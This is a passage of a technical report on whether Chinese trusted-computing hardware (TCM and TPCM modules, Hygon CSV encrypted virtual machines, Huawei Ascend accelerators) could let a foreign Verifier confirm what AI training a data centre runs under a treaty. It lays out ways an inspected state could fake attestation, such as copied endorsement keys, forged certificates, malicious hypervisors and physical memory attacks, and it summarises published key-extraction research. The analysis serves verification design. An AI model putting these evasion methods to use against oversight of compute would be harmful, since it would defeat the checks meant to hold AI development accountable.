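The "T" in "GM/T" marks a standard as recommended, but a maker who wants a Chinese certificate for a TCM has to meet GM/T 0011 and GM/T 0012.

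*Design of Compatibility Scheme on TCM Software Stack*, a paper in a Wuhan University journal, reports that programs written for a TPM could not use early TCMs without changes, because the cryptography and key management differed. The differences have since narrowed. *GB/T 29829-2022* dropped the old application interface, added a full set of module commands, and referred to the international standards that had adopted Chinese algorithms. The commands in *GM/T 0012-2020* have names similar to those in TPM 2.0, such as TCM2_Startup for TPM2_Startup.

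State bodies helped draft the standards. A university of the People's Liberation Army contributed to the 2012 edition of GM/T 0011, and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security contributed to GB/T 29829-2022, alongside Lenovo, Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. Their involvement, like the NSA's in American standards, is weak grounds for suspicion when the text is public. A flaw in a particular chip would be much harder to find than one in the published text.

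### How a TCM works, compared with TPM 2.0

A TCM stores measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software can't write a value of its choice into a register. It can only extend it with a new measurement $m$:

$$\text{PCR}_{\text{new}} = \text{SM3}(\text{PCR}_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

The symbol $\|$ means joining two strings end to end. Suppose a register starts at zero and the server measures its boot firmware $b$, bootloader $l$ and kernel $k$. The register then holds $\text{SM3}(\text{SM3}(\text{SM3}(0 \| b) \| l) \| k)$. A malicious program that starts later can add its own entries, but it can't remove the record of what ran before it. The machine also keeps a log of each measurement, so a Verifier can repeat the calculation from the log and check that the result matches the register. AMD's measurement is fixed when a virtual machine starts, whereas a register can also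 cover programs that load later, if a trustworthy program measures them.

The State Cryptography Administration's *GM/T 0011-2023* (2023) defines three roots of trust for the platform, for measuring, storing the results and reporting them. The TCM stores and reports the results. Measurement follows the usual chain from the boot code up to the operating system's services, and the standard relies on the component's producer to guarantee the first piece of code. If a check fails, the platform reports it and follows the policy its owner has set.

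The manufacturer creates a unique SM2 key pair for each module, called the endorsement key, which identifies the module. The private key must never leave the module. The module generates one or more attestation keys and signs reports with those instead of the endorsement key, which lets its owner present different identities to different parties.

A certificate authority needs evidence that an attestation key is inside a genuine module. In TPM 2.0, the authority first checks the endorsement key's certificate. It then encrypts a random secret so that only a module holding both the endorsement key and the named attestation key will release it. If the owner returns the secret, the authority signs a certificate for the attestation key. The Chinese standard also allows the authority to require evidence that the key is in a TCM.

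An owner might still try to use the attestation key to sign a fake report written on another computer. To prevent this, the module begins every genuine report with a special value, and it signs outside data only if given a ticket proving that the data could not be mistaken for one of its own reports.

TPM 2.0 has the same mechanisms, and the two standards no longer differ in their list of algorithms. Li and Liu note that TPM 2.0 included SM2, SM3 and SM4 by 2015. The Trusted Computing Group added a template for SM2 endorsement keys in 2018, according to the change history in its *TCG EK Credential Profile for TPM Family 2.0 Level 0* (2024). In 2020, it added SM2 encryption to the draft TPM standard after a proposal from its Greater China members.

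| | TPM 2.0 | Current TCM |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | RSA, elliptic curves, SHA-2 and AES, with SM2, SM3 and SM4 as options | SM2, SM3 and SM4 |
| Key hierarchy | Secret seeds inside the module, from which storage keys derive | The same, plus a platform encryption key |
| Platform identity | Endorsement key and attestation keys | The same; the 2012 edition called the second a platform identity key |
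| Integrity report | Signed register values and an event log | The same |
| Who certifies the endorsement key | Usually the maker, sometimes under a commercial authority's root | "A trusted party" |
| Who tests the module | Laboratories in several countries | Laboratories that the Chinese state accredits |

One real difference is that the platform encryption key can be generated outside the module. The 2012 edition has functions for requesting a certificate for this key and then importing the key. China's public-key systems commonly give a user one key pair for signing and another for encryption, and a key management centre creates the encryption pair and keeps a copy. Such a copy would matter for the secrecy of stored data, but it would not help anyone forge a report, because the module signs reports with a different key.

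### Who vouches for the keys

As with AMD's chips, a verifier can trust a TPM's key only as much as it trusts the company that certified it. Microsoft's *Install trusted TPM root certificates* gives administrators a package with every TPM vendor's certificates and tells them to delete the folders of any vendor their organisation doesn't trust. Some makers have another company sign their root certificates. The European chip maker STMicroelectronics, for example, says in *ST Trusted Platform Module (TPM) endorsement key (EK) certificates* that it uses GlobalSign, an independent certificate authority. GlobalSign's signature makes it harder for an impostor to pose as STMicroelectronics, but it wouldn't stop STMicroelectronics from certifying a key stored on a laptop outside any TPM.

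For a TCM, the State Cryptography Administration requires a "trusted party" to sign the endorsement key's certificate before anyone uses the platform. The party could be the maker or a separate authority, but neither would give an American Verifier much independence from the Chinese government. A Chinese company that offers electronic certification services to the public needs a licence from the industry ministry and the cryptography administration's approval for its use of cryptography. The State Council's 2023 regulations on commercial cryptography put the administration in charge of planning and managing the roots of the national certification system.

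If the manufacturer keeps a copy of an endorsement key, the challenge with the encrypted secret won't detect the deception. A program on a laptop can decrypt the secret with the copied key, obtain a valid certificate for its own attestation key, and use that key to sign any register values. This would fool an honest certificate authority as well as the Verifier. A foreign authority at the top of the chain would therefore help only if it also watched the factory create the keys.

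### What the TPCM adds

*GB/T 40650-2021* defines the TPCM as a component that runs in parallel with the computer's own hardware and software. It provides active measurement and active control as well as a TPM's reporting functions. It uses the TCM for cryptography and does not replace it. Supporters call the approach "Trusted Computing 3.0" and often compare it to an immune system.

openEuler's *Trusted Platform Control Module* explains how it works on one Huawei server, the TaiShan 200. (openEuler is an open-source version of Linux that Huawei started.) The server has a computing side, with the main processor, operating system and applications, and a protection side, where the TPCM has its own processor, memory and software. In the version that Huawei describes in *Trusted Computing 3.0*, the TPCM sits inside the baseboard management controller, a small computer that administrators use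 to switch a server on and off and to monitor it. A start then runs as follows.

1. The management controller receives power before anything else. In *Kunpeng Trusted Computing Architecture*, Huawei adds that a separate trusted core inside it starts before the core that handles ordinary management.
2. The TPCM measures the server's boot firmware, using the TCM's algorithms, before the main processor may execute anything.
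3. The chain continues through the bootloader and the Linux kernel, and the TPCM compares the results with reference values.
4. Once the operating system is running, an agent inside it collects code and data from the programs under protection and passes them to the TPCM. Software on the protection side checks them against a library of policies.
5. If a program breaks the policy, the TPCM can stop the process, block a kernel module, disable processor cores or reboot the server.

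The policies and reference values come from a management centre, a separate program that a third-party vendor supplies. *Dual system trusted terminal computing architecture based on TPCM RoT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for ordinary terminals in which the TPCM also controls the main processor's power supply. Shen Changxiang, the best-known advocate of Trusted Computing 3.0 in China, is a co-author.

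For the machine's owner, this is an improvement over a TPM or TCM. Corrupted boot firmware can't report a false hash of itself if a separate processor measures it first. The system also uses an allowlist, which openEuler's *Trusted Computing* contrasts with searching for viruses one by one. It blocks any modified or unrecognised program, including hackers' tools.

The advantage is less complete after the machine has started. The agent that collects data runs inside the operating system, so an intruder who controls the kernel might feed it clean copies of the code. Chinese engineers raised a similar objection to the TPM. openEuler's design partly addresses this problem by letting the TPCM inspect the computing side over the hardware bus, but the documentation doesn't specify how much memory the TPCM checks this way or how often.

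An outside Verifier gains much less, because the TPCM enforces the owner's policy. If an agreement bans a certain kind of training run, the data centre's operators can still add the training program to the allowlist, and the TPCM will then protect it from interference. Reports on the server's state go to the management centre, which the operators also run. A Verifier could ask for signed register values from the TCM, but the TPCM's extra controls don't make the signature more credible.

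The TPCM's powers could even make the Verifier's position worse. A TPM can only store hashes and sign them, but a TPCM can interrupt the processor, so malicious TPCM firmware might approve one program and then help load another. The design would be more useful if both governments had to sign every change to the allowlist, because the TPCM could then block a forbidden program instead of just recording it. The United States would still have to trust the firmware that enforced this rule.

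Outsiders examining a TPCM also have less documentation to work from. The TPCM standard, GB/T 40650, is about one-twentieth as long as the TCM standard, GB/T 29829, according to estimates by a company that sells translations of both. Its roughly ten pages describe interfaces and functions in general terms, without the command-by-command specification in the TCM standard, so manufacturers decide most of the details.

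### Who tests the modules, and what a foreigner can check

In 2015, according to Li and Liu, China's cryptography office tested each product, issued the certificate and supervised sales, and no independent laboratory took part. A maker submitted its design documents and then presented the product to a panel of eight to ten experts, at least half from outside the office. A result normally took four days. Hardware had to contain a certified Chinese security chip, because the office would not certify a general-purpose chip running the same published algorithms in software.

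The system has become somewhat less restrictive. The Cryptography Law, in force since January 2020, replaced compulsory approval of each model with certification that is voluntary for most products, according to Inside Privacy's *China Issued the Commercial Encryption Product Certification Catalogue*. The first catalogue, from May 2020, includes trusted computing platforms. Under the *Commercial Cryptography Product Certification Rules* (2020), a maker applies and submits the product for a type test. More than one laboratory can now do the testing, but the State Cryptography Administration must accredit each one, and the administration's own testing centre issues the certificates.

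Operators of important systems have little choice. If the law requires a network to use commercial cryptography, its operator must build the cryptography in from the start and have it assessed regularly under the State Cryptography Administration's *Measures for Security Assessment of Commercial Cryptography Applications* (2023). Only bodies accredited by the administration may carry out the assessments. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) notes that every province also has its own cryptography administration to enforce central decisions. The national administration is also the office of the Communist Party's leading group on cryptography.

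A Chinese certificate may well be good evidence that a module resists thieves and hackers, because Chinese banks and ministries need modules that do. But China, the state being inspected, controls the whole certification process, and it would have no reason to publish that it had found a feature its own security services wanted.

A foreigner can do some testing independently. English translations of the four current standards cost roughly $9,400 in total. GB/T 29829-2022 includes sample inputs and outputs for the commands, so a laboratory with a TCM card could send it the sample inputs and compare the answers. Getting the card out of China might require an export licence, because the Cryptography Law allows export controls on commercial cryptography that affects national security, with an exemption for mass-market consumer products. Comparing the answers would catch a faulty implementation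 of SM3, but it wouldn't reveal whether the maker had kept a copy of the endorsement key, or whether someone who knew a secret constant could predict the module's random numbers.

Software for checking reports is less of an obstacle. Huawei has published an open-source attestation program for its servers, but the Trusted Computing Group's *Huawei launches open-source Kunpeng Security Libraries project* listed support for the TCM and TPCM as future work.

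In October 2024 the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2024), certified the NS350, a TPM chip from Nations Technologies, a Shenzhen company that helped draft the TCM standards. A laboratory run by Thales and the French space agency had tested the chip at level EAL4+ of the Common Criteria, an international scheme whose levels run from 1 to 7. The chip's cryptography departed from French recommendations in some respects, but the evaluators found no weakness that an attacker of the assumed strength could exploit. ANSSI warns that its certificate does not guarantee that the chip is free of exploitable flaws. Under the scheme's worldwide agreement, which the United States has joined, other members need to recognise the result only up to level 2.

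The French case shows that a Chinese maker will let a Western laboratory evaluate a security chip when it wants foreign customers. A TCM could presumably be evaluated the same way, since its design is now so similar. Huawei likewise reports Common Criteria certificates at EAL4+ or 5+ for the boot firmware, security module and management controller of its Kunpeng servers. However, these evaluations test whether an outsider can break the product, and they rely on the maker's cooperation. ANSSI certified one version of one chip, and its certificate does not show that a chip in a Chinese server rack is the same one, or that nobody else holds its keys.

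### What Chinese law requires of vendors

Four legal texts are relevant to what the Chinese state could demand from a module maker. The Cryptography Law of 2019 protects companies in some respects. It requires regulators to treat foreign-invested companies equally and forbids officials to use administrative pressure to force technology transfers. Article 31 bars the cryptography administration and other relevant departments from requiring companies or test bodies to disclose source code and other proprietary cryptographic information. A company could perhaps cite this if a regulator asked for its root key. But the law also places all cryptographic work under the Party's leadership, and it doesn't mention requests from intelligence agencies.

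The State Council's revised regulations on commercial cryptography, in force since July 2023, repeat the ban on demanding source code. They also let inspectors enter a company's premises, question its managers and copy contracts and other records. These are ordinary regulatory powers, and nothing in them requires a vendor to weaken a product.

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 goes further by requiring every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep secret what they learn of it (Article 7). Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request this help. Anyone who obstructs their lawful work risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the conduct amounts to a crime. The law also requires the agencies to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations, but it sets out no procedure for a company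 to contest a request.

The fourth text, a set of rules on security flaws that three Chinese agencies issued in July 2021, creates a more routine problem. A vendor that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. People who find flaws may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's maker. If a Chinese researcher discovered a way to forge a TCM's reports, the Chinese government could know within days, but the researcher would risk breaking the rules by warning an American Verifier. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traces how flaws reported to the ministry can reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

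### The dispute over secret help

Huawei argues that none of this obliges it to sabotage its products. In 2018 it filed a declaration by two lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun with the US Federal Communications Commission. The lawyers argued that Chinese law does not give the government the power to make equipment manufacturers plant backdoors or eavesdropping devices, and that the duty to give technical assistance in terrorism cases falls on telecommunications operators and internet providers. In March 2019 the Chinese premier, Li Keqiang, said that China had not asked and would not ask its companies to spy on other countries.

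Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied in *The Zhong Lun Declaration on the Obligations of Huawei and Other Chinese Companies under Chinese Law* (2019). He found the lawyers' reading of the statutes unpersuasive and thought it missed the larger point that Chinese courts do not restrain the Party or the security services when either wants something from a company. Jeremy Daum of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (2024). He thinks foreign commentators read too much into Article 7, which is vague and has few details on enforcement, but that its precise wording matters little because the state has other ways of applying pressure.

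Clarke and Daum are probably right that the wording matters less than the lack of an independent court. The Zhong Lun lawyers may well be right that no statute explicitly orders a chip maker to certify a false key. But that would not be enough for a Verifier, which would need a reason to expect that a company would refuse such an order or that the refusal would become public. The duty of secrecy in Article 7 makes both less likely.

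A Chinese inspector could raise a similar worry about American vendors. US surveillance law lets the government secretly compel communications providers to assist it, though it doesn't clearly reach companies that only make chips. But when a US court ordered Apple in 2016 to write software that would weaken an iPhone's security, Apple publicly refused and contested the order. The government dropped the case after it found another way into the phone. There is no public record of a Chinese chip maker doing anything similar to what Apple did.

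## Hygon CSV: encrypted virtual machines derived from AMD's design

Hygon's server processors do not need a separate module such as a TCM to sign reports, because they contain a secure processor like AMD's. Hygon based its first server processors on AMD's first-generation Epyc design, which it licensed from AMD, and developed China Secure Virtualization (CSV) from the SEV technology in those chips. Western researchers have published attacks on SEV since 2017 but seem to have published almost nothing on CSV, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from Hygon's documentation and open-source code, and from comparison with AMD.

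### What memory encryption leaves open

AMD's first version of SEV encrypted memory and did little else to protect a running virtual machine. AMD lists the cipher as 128-bit AES in a mode called XEX, which mixes each block of data with a value computed from its address:

$$C = E_K\big(P \oplus T(a)\big) \oplus T(a)$$

Here $P$ is the data, $a$ is its physical address, $K$ is the virtual machine's key, and $T(a)$ is a value computed from the address, called a tweak. The hypervisor can read only $C$. If it copies $C$ to a different address, the tweak should make the block decrypt to nonsense. But the formula does not depend on time, so the hypervisor can save $C$ and later write it back to the same address, and the virtual machine will decrypt the old data correctly.

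In *Secure Encrypted Virtualization is Unsecure!*, Du, Ying and colleagues (2017) at Tangram Technologies in Shanghai also found a flaw in how AMD computed the tweak. They used the flaw to gain full administrator rights inside an encrypted virtual machine. No SEV server was on sale yet, so they simulated the attack on an AMD Ryzen machine with a related encryption feature.

Another weakness was that the hypervisor controlled the nested page tables, which record where each of a virtual machine's pages is stored in physical memory. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (Buhren, Werling and Seifert, 2019) describes how Morbitzer and colleagues recovered all 2 gigabytes of a virtual machine's memory in plain text. They changed the table entries so that a server program inside the machine sent out confidential pages instead of the files it was supposed to send.

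Under a treaty, the inspected state would run the hypervisor. The state could launch an approved program, obtain a correct attestation, and then try to change the program in memory. The launch measurement would stay the same, so the Verifier would depend on the processor to prevent such changes.

### Three generations of CSV

*HYGON Secure Virtualization*, a document for the Linux kernel by the Hygon engineer Jiang, describes three generations of CSV. The first, called simply CSV, encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key, which the secure processor manages. CSV2 also encrypts the virtual machine's processor registers, which hold the values a program is working on. Otherwise, the hypervisor could read those values whenever the virtual machine paused.

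Hygon's first two generations of CSV closely match AMD's SEV and SEV-ES (Encrypted State), even in small details. Software uses the CPUID instruction to check which features a processor supports. Hygon's processors report these two features through the same CPUID query as AMD's, 0x8000001f, and in the same bits of the result, 1 and 3. AMD introduced SEV-ES with its second Epyc generation, after the one that Hygon licensed, but it had published an overview of the feature in February 2017. Hygon may therefore have built CSV2 partly from public documents.

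CSV3 departs further from AMD's design. The hypervisor sets aside some memory and hands it to the secure processor, which then builds and manages the nested page tables. Isolation hardware in the chip blocks all outside reads and writes to a virtual machine's private memory, and only the secure processor can configure that hardware. The hypervisor can no longer rearrange the tables as Morbitzer and colleagues did.

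AMD's third generation, SEV-SNP, solves the same problem differently. The hypervisor keeps control of the nested page tables, but the processor checks memory accesses against a second table, the Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of each physical page and the address the owner uses for it. If the hypervisor moves a page, the virtual machine gets an error. At first, SEV-SNP still let the hypervisor read encrypted memory. Since the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext, researchers could infer secrets by watching which blocks changed. AMD closed this gap in later chips with a feature called ciphertext hiding. CSV3's isolation hardware should have a similar effect, because it blocks outside reads as well as writes.

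A virtual machine still has to share some pages with its host, for example to send network traffic. A CSV3 machine needs the secure processor to change a page from private to shared, but can't contact it directly. Instead, the machine reads or writes one of two reserved pages, which causes a fault and passes control to the host. The host then forwards a command to the secure processor, which acts only if the fault came from one of those two pages. The host can refuse to forward the command, but it can't tamper with private memory in the process.

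| Generation | What it protects | AMD counterpart | What Hygon inherited | What is Hygon's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSV | Memory contents | SEV, Epyc 7001 | Secure processor, launch commands, order of the keys | Chinese algorithms |
| CSV2 | Registers as well | SEV-ES, Epyc 7002 | The feature and its place in CPUID | Little that Hygon documents |
| CSV3 | Page tables as well, and private memory against outside access | SEV-SNP, Epyc 7003 | The general aim | Isolation hardware, page tables run by the secure processor, secure calls |

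A Verifier would have good reason to insist on CSV3. Hygon's documents give no indication that CSV2 is stronger than its AMD counterpart, SEV-ES. AMD states in a security bulletin that the SEV-ES threat model does not cover a fully malicious hypervisor, and a Verifier would have to assume that a data centre run by the inspected state has one.

### How a virtual machine starts

Hygon's *csv-rs 0.1.0*, an open-source Rust library, shows the launch sequence, whose steps are almost the same as in AMD's first SEV.

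1. The virtual machine's owner checks the platform's certificates, then sends a policy and the data needed to set up an encrypted channel to the secure processor.
2. The secure processor creates a protected context for the new machine, with its own memory key.
3. The host loads the starting software, and the secure processor encrypts it. For CSV2, it also encrypts the starting values of the registers.
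4. The secure processor returns a measurement of what it has loaded.
5. If the measurement is right, the owner sends a secret, such as the key to an encrypted disk, and the secure processor places it in the machine's memory.
6. The secure processor closes the launch, and the machine runs.

The policy is a 32-bit number that limits what the host may do. Its first six bits have the same meanings as in AMD's policy. For instance, they can forbid debugging, which would let the host read memory in plain text, or forbid moving the virtual machine to another server. Hygon uses the next ten bits, which AMD left unused, for a CSV3 flag, a rule on sharing internal identifiers, and minimum versions for two of its signing keys.

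Hygon also seems to have made the launch check stricter. In a post on confidential containers, Alibaba Cloud explains that the user gives the secure processor the expected measurement in advance, and the launch fails if the actual one differs. In AMD's first SEV, the owner compared the measurements and withheld the disk key if they didn't match. SEV-SNP offers an optional check like Hygon's, using a signed statement from the owner. Blocking the launch of a modified machine is useful to a cloud customer, but less so to a Verifier, because the inspected state launches the machine and would supply the expected measurement.

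### What the report contains

A running virtual machine can ask the secure processor for a report at any time. It sends 64 bytes of its choice, which can hold the Verifier's nonce. The report contains those bytes, the launch measurement, the policy, and an identifier and version number chosen by the machine's owner. The secure processor signs all of this and attaches a certificate and the chip's serial number.

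Hygon supports two report formats. CSV and CSV2 can produce only the older, shorter one. CSV3 can produce the newer one if its firmware is build 2337 or later. The newer format adds the firmware's build number and five registers for runtime measurements. The first register always equals the launch measurement, and software can extend others to record later events, much as it extends the registers of a TCM. AMD's reports have no such registers, although Intel's competing technology, TDX, has some with the same name. Hygon's registers could help a Verifier that needs to know which training program a machine loaded after it started.

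Linux support for these features is recent. In December 2024, a member of Hygon's developer group was still asking for CSV3 attestation to be added to one of the main Chinese versions of the Linux kernel (wojiaohanliyang, 2024, *Support attestation in Hygon CSV3 Guest*).

### From Hygon's root key to the chip

Hygon's code gives the whole chain of signatures for a report from one of its server processors:

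$$\text{HRK} \rightarrow \text{HSK} \rightarrow \text{CEK} \rightarrow \text{PEK} \rightarrow \text{report}$$

The Hygon Root Key (HRK) signs the certificate of the Hygon Signing Key (HSK), which signs the certificate of the Chip Endorsement Key (CEK). Each chip has its own CEK, which signs the certificate of the Platform Endorsement Key (PEK). The PEK signs the attestation report. According to Buhren and colleagues, the first version of AMD's SEV had the same order of keys, with AMD's root and signing keys at the top.

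The code that checks the lower part of the chain, also from Hygon, requires a second signature on the PEK from an owner certificate authority (OCA). In AMD's design, the OCA is the company that runs the server, which under a treaty would normally be on the inspected side. If American inspectors held the OCA key and signed each PEK on site, later reports could show that the same PEK was still in use, but not that nobody had copied it.

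Hygon assigns SM2 to every signature in the chain, including the root's, and uses SM2 for key exchange and SM3 for hashing.

| Purpose | AMD's first SEV | Hygon CSV |
|---|---|---|
| Root signatures | RSA | SM2 |
| Chip and platform signatures | ECDSA | SM2 |
| Key exchange for the encrypted channel | Elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman | SM2 key exchange |
| Measurement | SHA-256 | SM3 |
| Memory encryption | AES-128 | A Chinese cipher, probably SM4 |

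The last entry is an inference, because neither Alibaba Cloud nor Jiang names the memory cipher. Alibaba Cloud says only that CSV is implemented with Chinese cryptographic algorithms. SM4 is the obvious candidate because it has the same block and key sizes as AES-128.

Hygon's AI accelerators, which it calls DCUs, can also sign reports. Their chain is one step shorter because the CEK signs the report directly. Hygon's code sends the same 64 bytes to every DCU in a server, so a Verifier could challenge them all with one nonce. The code then checks that the bytes match and verifies each signature from the HRK down to the report. It doesn't consult a revocation list, which AMD provides for its own chips.

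Hygon serves the certificates itself, from cert.hygon.cn, and the library's built-in copy of the root certificate also came from Hygon's site. A Verifier could save its own copy of the root and check the signatures with independent software. This would protect against errors or tricks in Hygon's checking code, but not against false certificates. Red Hat's *Introducing Confidential Containers Trustee* lists Hygon CSV among the kinds of evidence that Trustee, an open-source attestation service, can verify, along with AMD's, Intel's and Arm's.

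To fetch the HSK and CEK certificates, the software sends Hygon's server only the chip's serial number. A request to AMD's server for a SEV-SNP certificate also includes the patch level of each firmware component, according to IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service*. AMD adopted this arrangement after researchers demonstrated the risks of not having it.

### One key was enough

Buhren and colleagues studied AMD's first-generation Epyc chips, known as Naples, whose design was the starting point for Hygon's line. They extracted the CEK private keys of three processors. To prove it, they signed their paper's title with the keys and published the signatures, which anyone could verify with AMD's certificates.

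AMD had already fixed the firmware flaws the team used. However, Naples processors accepted any firmware AMD had ever signed, including the faulty versions, so whoever controlled a server could reinstall one. AMD told the team that it could prevent this by revoking the key that authenticated the old firmware. The team examined ten firmware files from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done so. Even revocation would not have invalidated CEKs that had already been extracted, because a chip's CEK never changed, even when its firmware was updated.

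An attacker with one extracted CEK could pose as a genuine SEV machine on hardware without SEV. The customer could not detect the fraud, because the certificate chain would be valid and the measurement would match the expected value. The attacker could also steal data from a fully patched server, even if its own chip had no flaw. If the customer's policy allowed migration, an attacker with access to the server's management system could request the virtual machine's migration to a new host, present the stolen key as that host's identity, and decrypt the memory. Buhren and colleagues concluded that SEV on Naples could not protect a customer from a dishonest cloud provider, and that software alone could not fix the problem.

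In the earlier example of a laptop posing as chip number 4071, the maker had to certify a chip that did not exist. A data centre with an extracted key could fake a machine without the maker's help, using a real chip's certificate. A Verifier that kept an inventory could notice many servers reporting the same serial number, so a cheater would need a separate key for each machine it wanted to fake. This check would offer little protection if extraction were routine, because an inspected state would have thousands of chips to extract keys from.

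### What AMD changed, and whether Hygon did

Buhren and colleagues proposed making the chip's key depend on its firmware. In the old design, the chip derived the CEK from a secret $S$ fused into it at the factory. In the proposed one, it would derive the key in stages:

$$S_1 = \text{KDF}(v_1, S), \qquad S_2 = \text{KDF}(v_2, S_1), \qquad \text{CEK} = \text{KDF}(S_2)$$

KDF is a one-way key derivation function, $v_1$ is the version of the secure processor's operating system, and $v_2$ is the version of its SEV firmware. Only the permanent boot code would handle $S$, and the SEV firmware would receive only $S_2$. If an attacker broke version 5 and stole its key, a customer could ask AMD for the version 6 certificate, which the stolen key would not match.

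AMD built the same idea into SEV-SNP's signing keys. Asad and colleagues write that a SEV-SNP report also includes the oldest firmware version the platform can roll back to, so a Verifier can refuse machines that could return to faulty firmware.

The equations also show that anyone who learns the secret at the start of the chain, as Shen and Qin did on the first SEV-SNP processors, can compute the keys for every version. AMD's redesign therefore made theft much harder but not impossible.

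Hygon's public code looks more like AMD's old design than its new one. The keys are in the same order as on Naples, and a certificate request does not name a firmware version. But the policy in Hygon's code can require a minimum version of the CEK, so Hygon can apparently replace a chip's key. The code does not show whether a firmware update triggers the change, or whether the chip refuses old firmware. The build number in CSV3's longer report doesn't resolve either question, because the firmware fills it in and faulty firmware could give a false number.

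No one outside Hygon appears to have published a security test of its secure processor. Gu and colleagues tested the speed and design of a secure connection on a Hygon server, but they assumed that nobody could forge the attestation. BestHub's *How HaiGuang’s Self‑Developed Security Tech Neutralizes CVE‑2024‑56161 in AMD‑Like CPUs* repeats a claim that Hygon's own keys and boot process make its chips immune to a recent AMD flaw (HaiGuang is Hygon's Chinese name). The claim is plausible, since Hygon controls its own signing keys, but BestHub is a content aggregator and a weak source.

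One obvious experiment is to try the StackWarp attack on Hygon's processors. The German research centre CISPA, whose researchers developed StackWarp, reports that it can take over a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP on AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 when hyperthreading is on. Hygon started from Naples, which uses the Zen 1 core design, but has changed its processors since, so StackWarp may or may not work on them.

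The lack of published attacks is only weak evidence that CSV is secure. Researchers could easily buy an Epyc server, but Hygon sells mainly in China and has been on a US trade blacklist since 2019. Chinese researchers have better access to the chips, but the 2021 rules on security flaws restrict what they may tell foreigners before publication. A Verifier that wanted evidence on CSV would probably have to buy Hygon servers and pay for a study like that of Buhren and colleagues.

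### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

Besides exploiting firmware bugs, the inspected state could try physical attacks like TEE.fail, Battering RAM and BadRAM, which researchers presented in 2025 and 2026 against AMD's and Intel's protected memory. AMD's Reverse Map Table checks requests that pass through the processor, so it can't stop someone who intercepts the traffic between the processor and the memory. Encryption still hides that data, but an interceptor may learn something by comparing encrypted blocks, or return an old block in place of a new one.

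AMD still treats such attacks as outside SEV-SNP's threat model, but has started to defend against some of them. Asad and colleagues report that current firmware checks at boot whether two addresses lead to the same memory, and records the result in the attestation report. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack, which requires physical access and might let an attacker run code on the secure processor. AMD began issuing fixes for several Epyc generations in December 2025, and the attestation report shows whether a machine has them. AMD also lists mitigations for physical attacks among the features of its Epyc 9006 processors.

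None of these researchers published results for Hygon chips, and their attacks may not work on CSV because of its memory cipher, the way it computes tweaks or its firmware checks. But there is reason for concern, because CSV3's isolation hardware is inside the processor, as AMD's is, and Jiang describes no cryptographic check that would reveal a changed or outdated block. Hygon's longer report format also has no field showing a Verifier whether the chip has passed a test for memory tampering.

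Physical attacks would matter most if the cheater could not get help from Hygon, as might be the case for a company or provincial government hiding a training run from Beijing. The Chinese state could instead order Hygon to certify a false key or sign firmware that gives false reports, which would be easier and leave fewer traces. It could not give such orders to the maker of American chips in a Chinese data centre, so physical attacks on those chips would be among its main options.

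### Adding a second authority

Some Chinese users of CSV already want a root of trust that Hygon does not control. In October 2025, CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, published a description of a system that combines CSV attestation with a TPM. Its developers wanted to reduce a company's dependence on its processor vendor. They had put a first version into production on Hygon servers and were working on support for AMD and Intel.

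The second authority in this system is a "Privacy CA", which certifies the attestation key of each server's physical TPM. A company could run its own Privacy CA, or a whole industry could share one. Each confidential virtual machine has a virtual TPM, a program that does a TPM's job for that machine alone. When the virtual machine starts, its virtual TPM creates its own key. The hypervisor passes a certificate request to the physical TPM, which works with the Privacy CA to issue the certificate. The virtual TPM then measures the software and signs a report.

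The Verifier receives two reports, one with signatures that chain to the Privacy CA and one with signatures that chain to Hygon's root key. If it requires both, a false certificate from Hygon is no longer enough to make a laptop pass as a server.

This helps only if the two authorities are independent of each other, which in a treaty means that they don't answer to the same government. A Privacy CA run by a Chinese cloud company would protect that company from Hygon, but the Chinese government could give orders to both. The verifier would also have to trust the module's maker, which could deceive a Privacy CA if it had kept a copy of the module's keys.

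| Who runs the Privacy CA | Who makes the TPM | What a state that already controls Hygon would still need |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company | A Chinese company | The cooperation of those two companies |
| A US agency | A Chinese company | A copy of a TPM's keys from its maker |
| A US agency | A maker that the US trusts | A Hygon chip that gives false measurements |

Even the arrangement in the last row depends on Hygon. The virtual TPM runs on Hygon's processor and keeps its keys in memory that Hygon's secure processor manages. Dishonest firmware could copy those keys, or start one program and let the virtual TPM record another. The physical TPM would then vouch for a machine that had sent it false information, even though the physical TPM itself was working correctly. The United States would gain assurance that each report involved a particular module that its inspectors had approved,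 which would make it harder to report servers that don't exist. But it would still have to trust Hygon about what software those servers were running.

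## Huawei Ascend: boot security and confidential computing on an AI accelerator

Hygon's CSV protects work on a server's main processor, but most of the computing in AI training happens on accelerators. The best-selling Chinese ones are Huawei's Ascend chips, which Huawei calls neural processing units (NPUs). Huawei advertises secure boot, confidential computing and remote attestation for them but gives few technical details. Researchers at its Zurich laboratory have published a much more detailed design, though they tested it on only one chip at a time.

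### What Huawei documents about its products

The main public account, a white paper on computing security by Huawei (2025), describes a hardware root of trust inside both the NPU and the server's baseboard management controller. This supports secure boot, in which the chip runs firmware only if it carries a valid signature. According to openUBMC, an open-source project for management controllers, such roots of trust commonly include fixed boot code and fuses into which the maker burns a hash of the root public key. Huawei's *Hardware RoT* describes a similar arrangement in its Kunpeng server processors, whose fuses also hold a secret root key.

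Secure boot leaves Huawei in control of the firmware. A data centre's operators can't install their own version, which helps the Verifier if the operators are cheating without Huawei's help. But secure boot by itself gives an outsider no evidence of which firmware is running.

Huawei also lists support for DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), an international method of tying a chip's keys to its firmware. If $D$ is a secret in the chip and $f$ is the first piece of replaceable firmware, the boot code computes

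$$S = F\big(D,\ H(f)\big)$$

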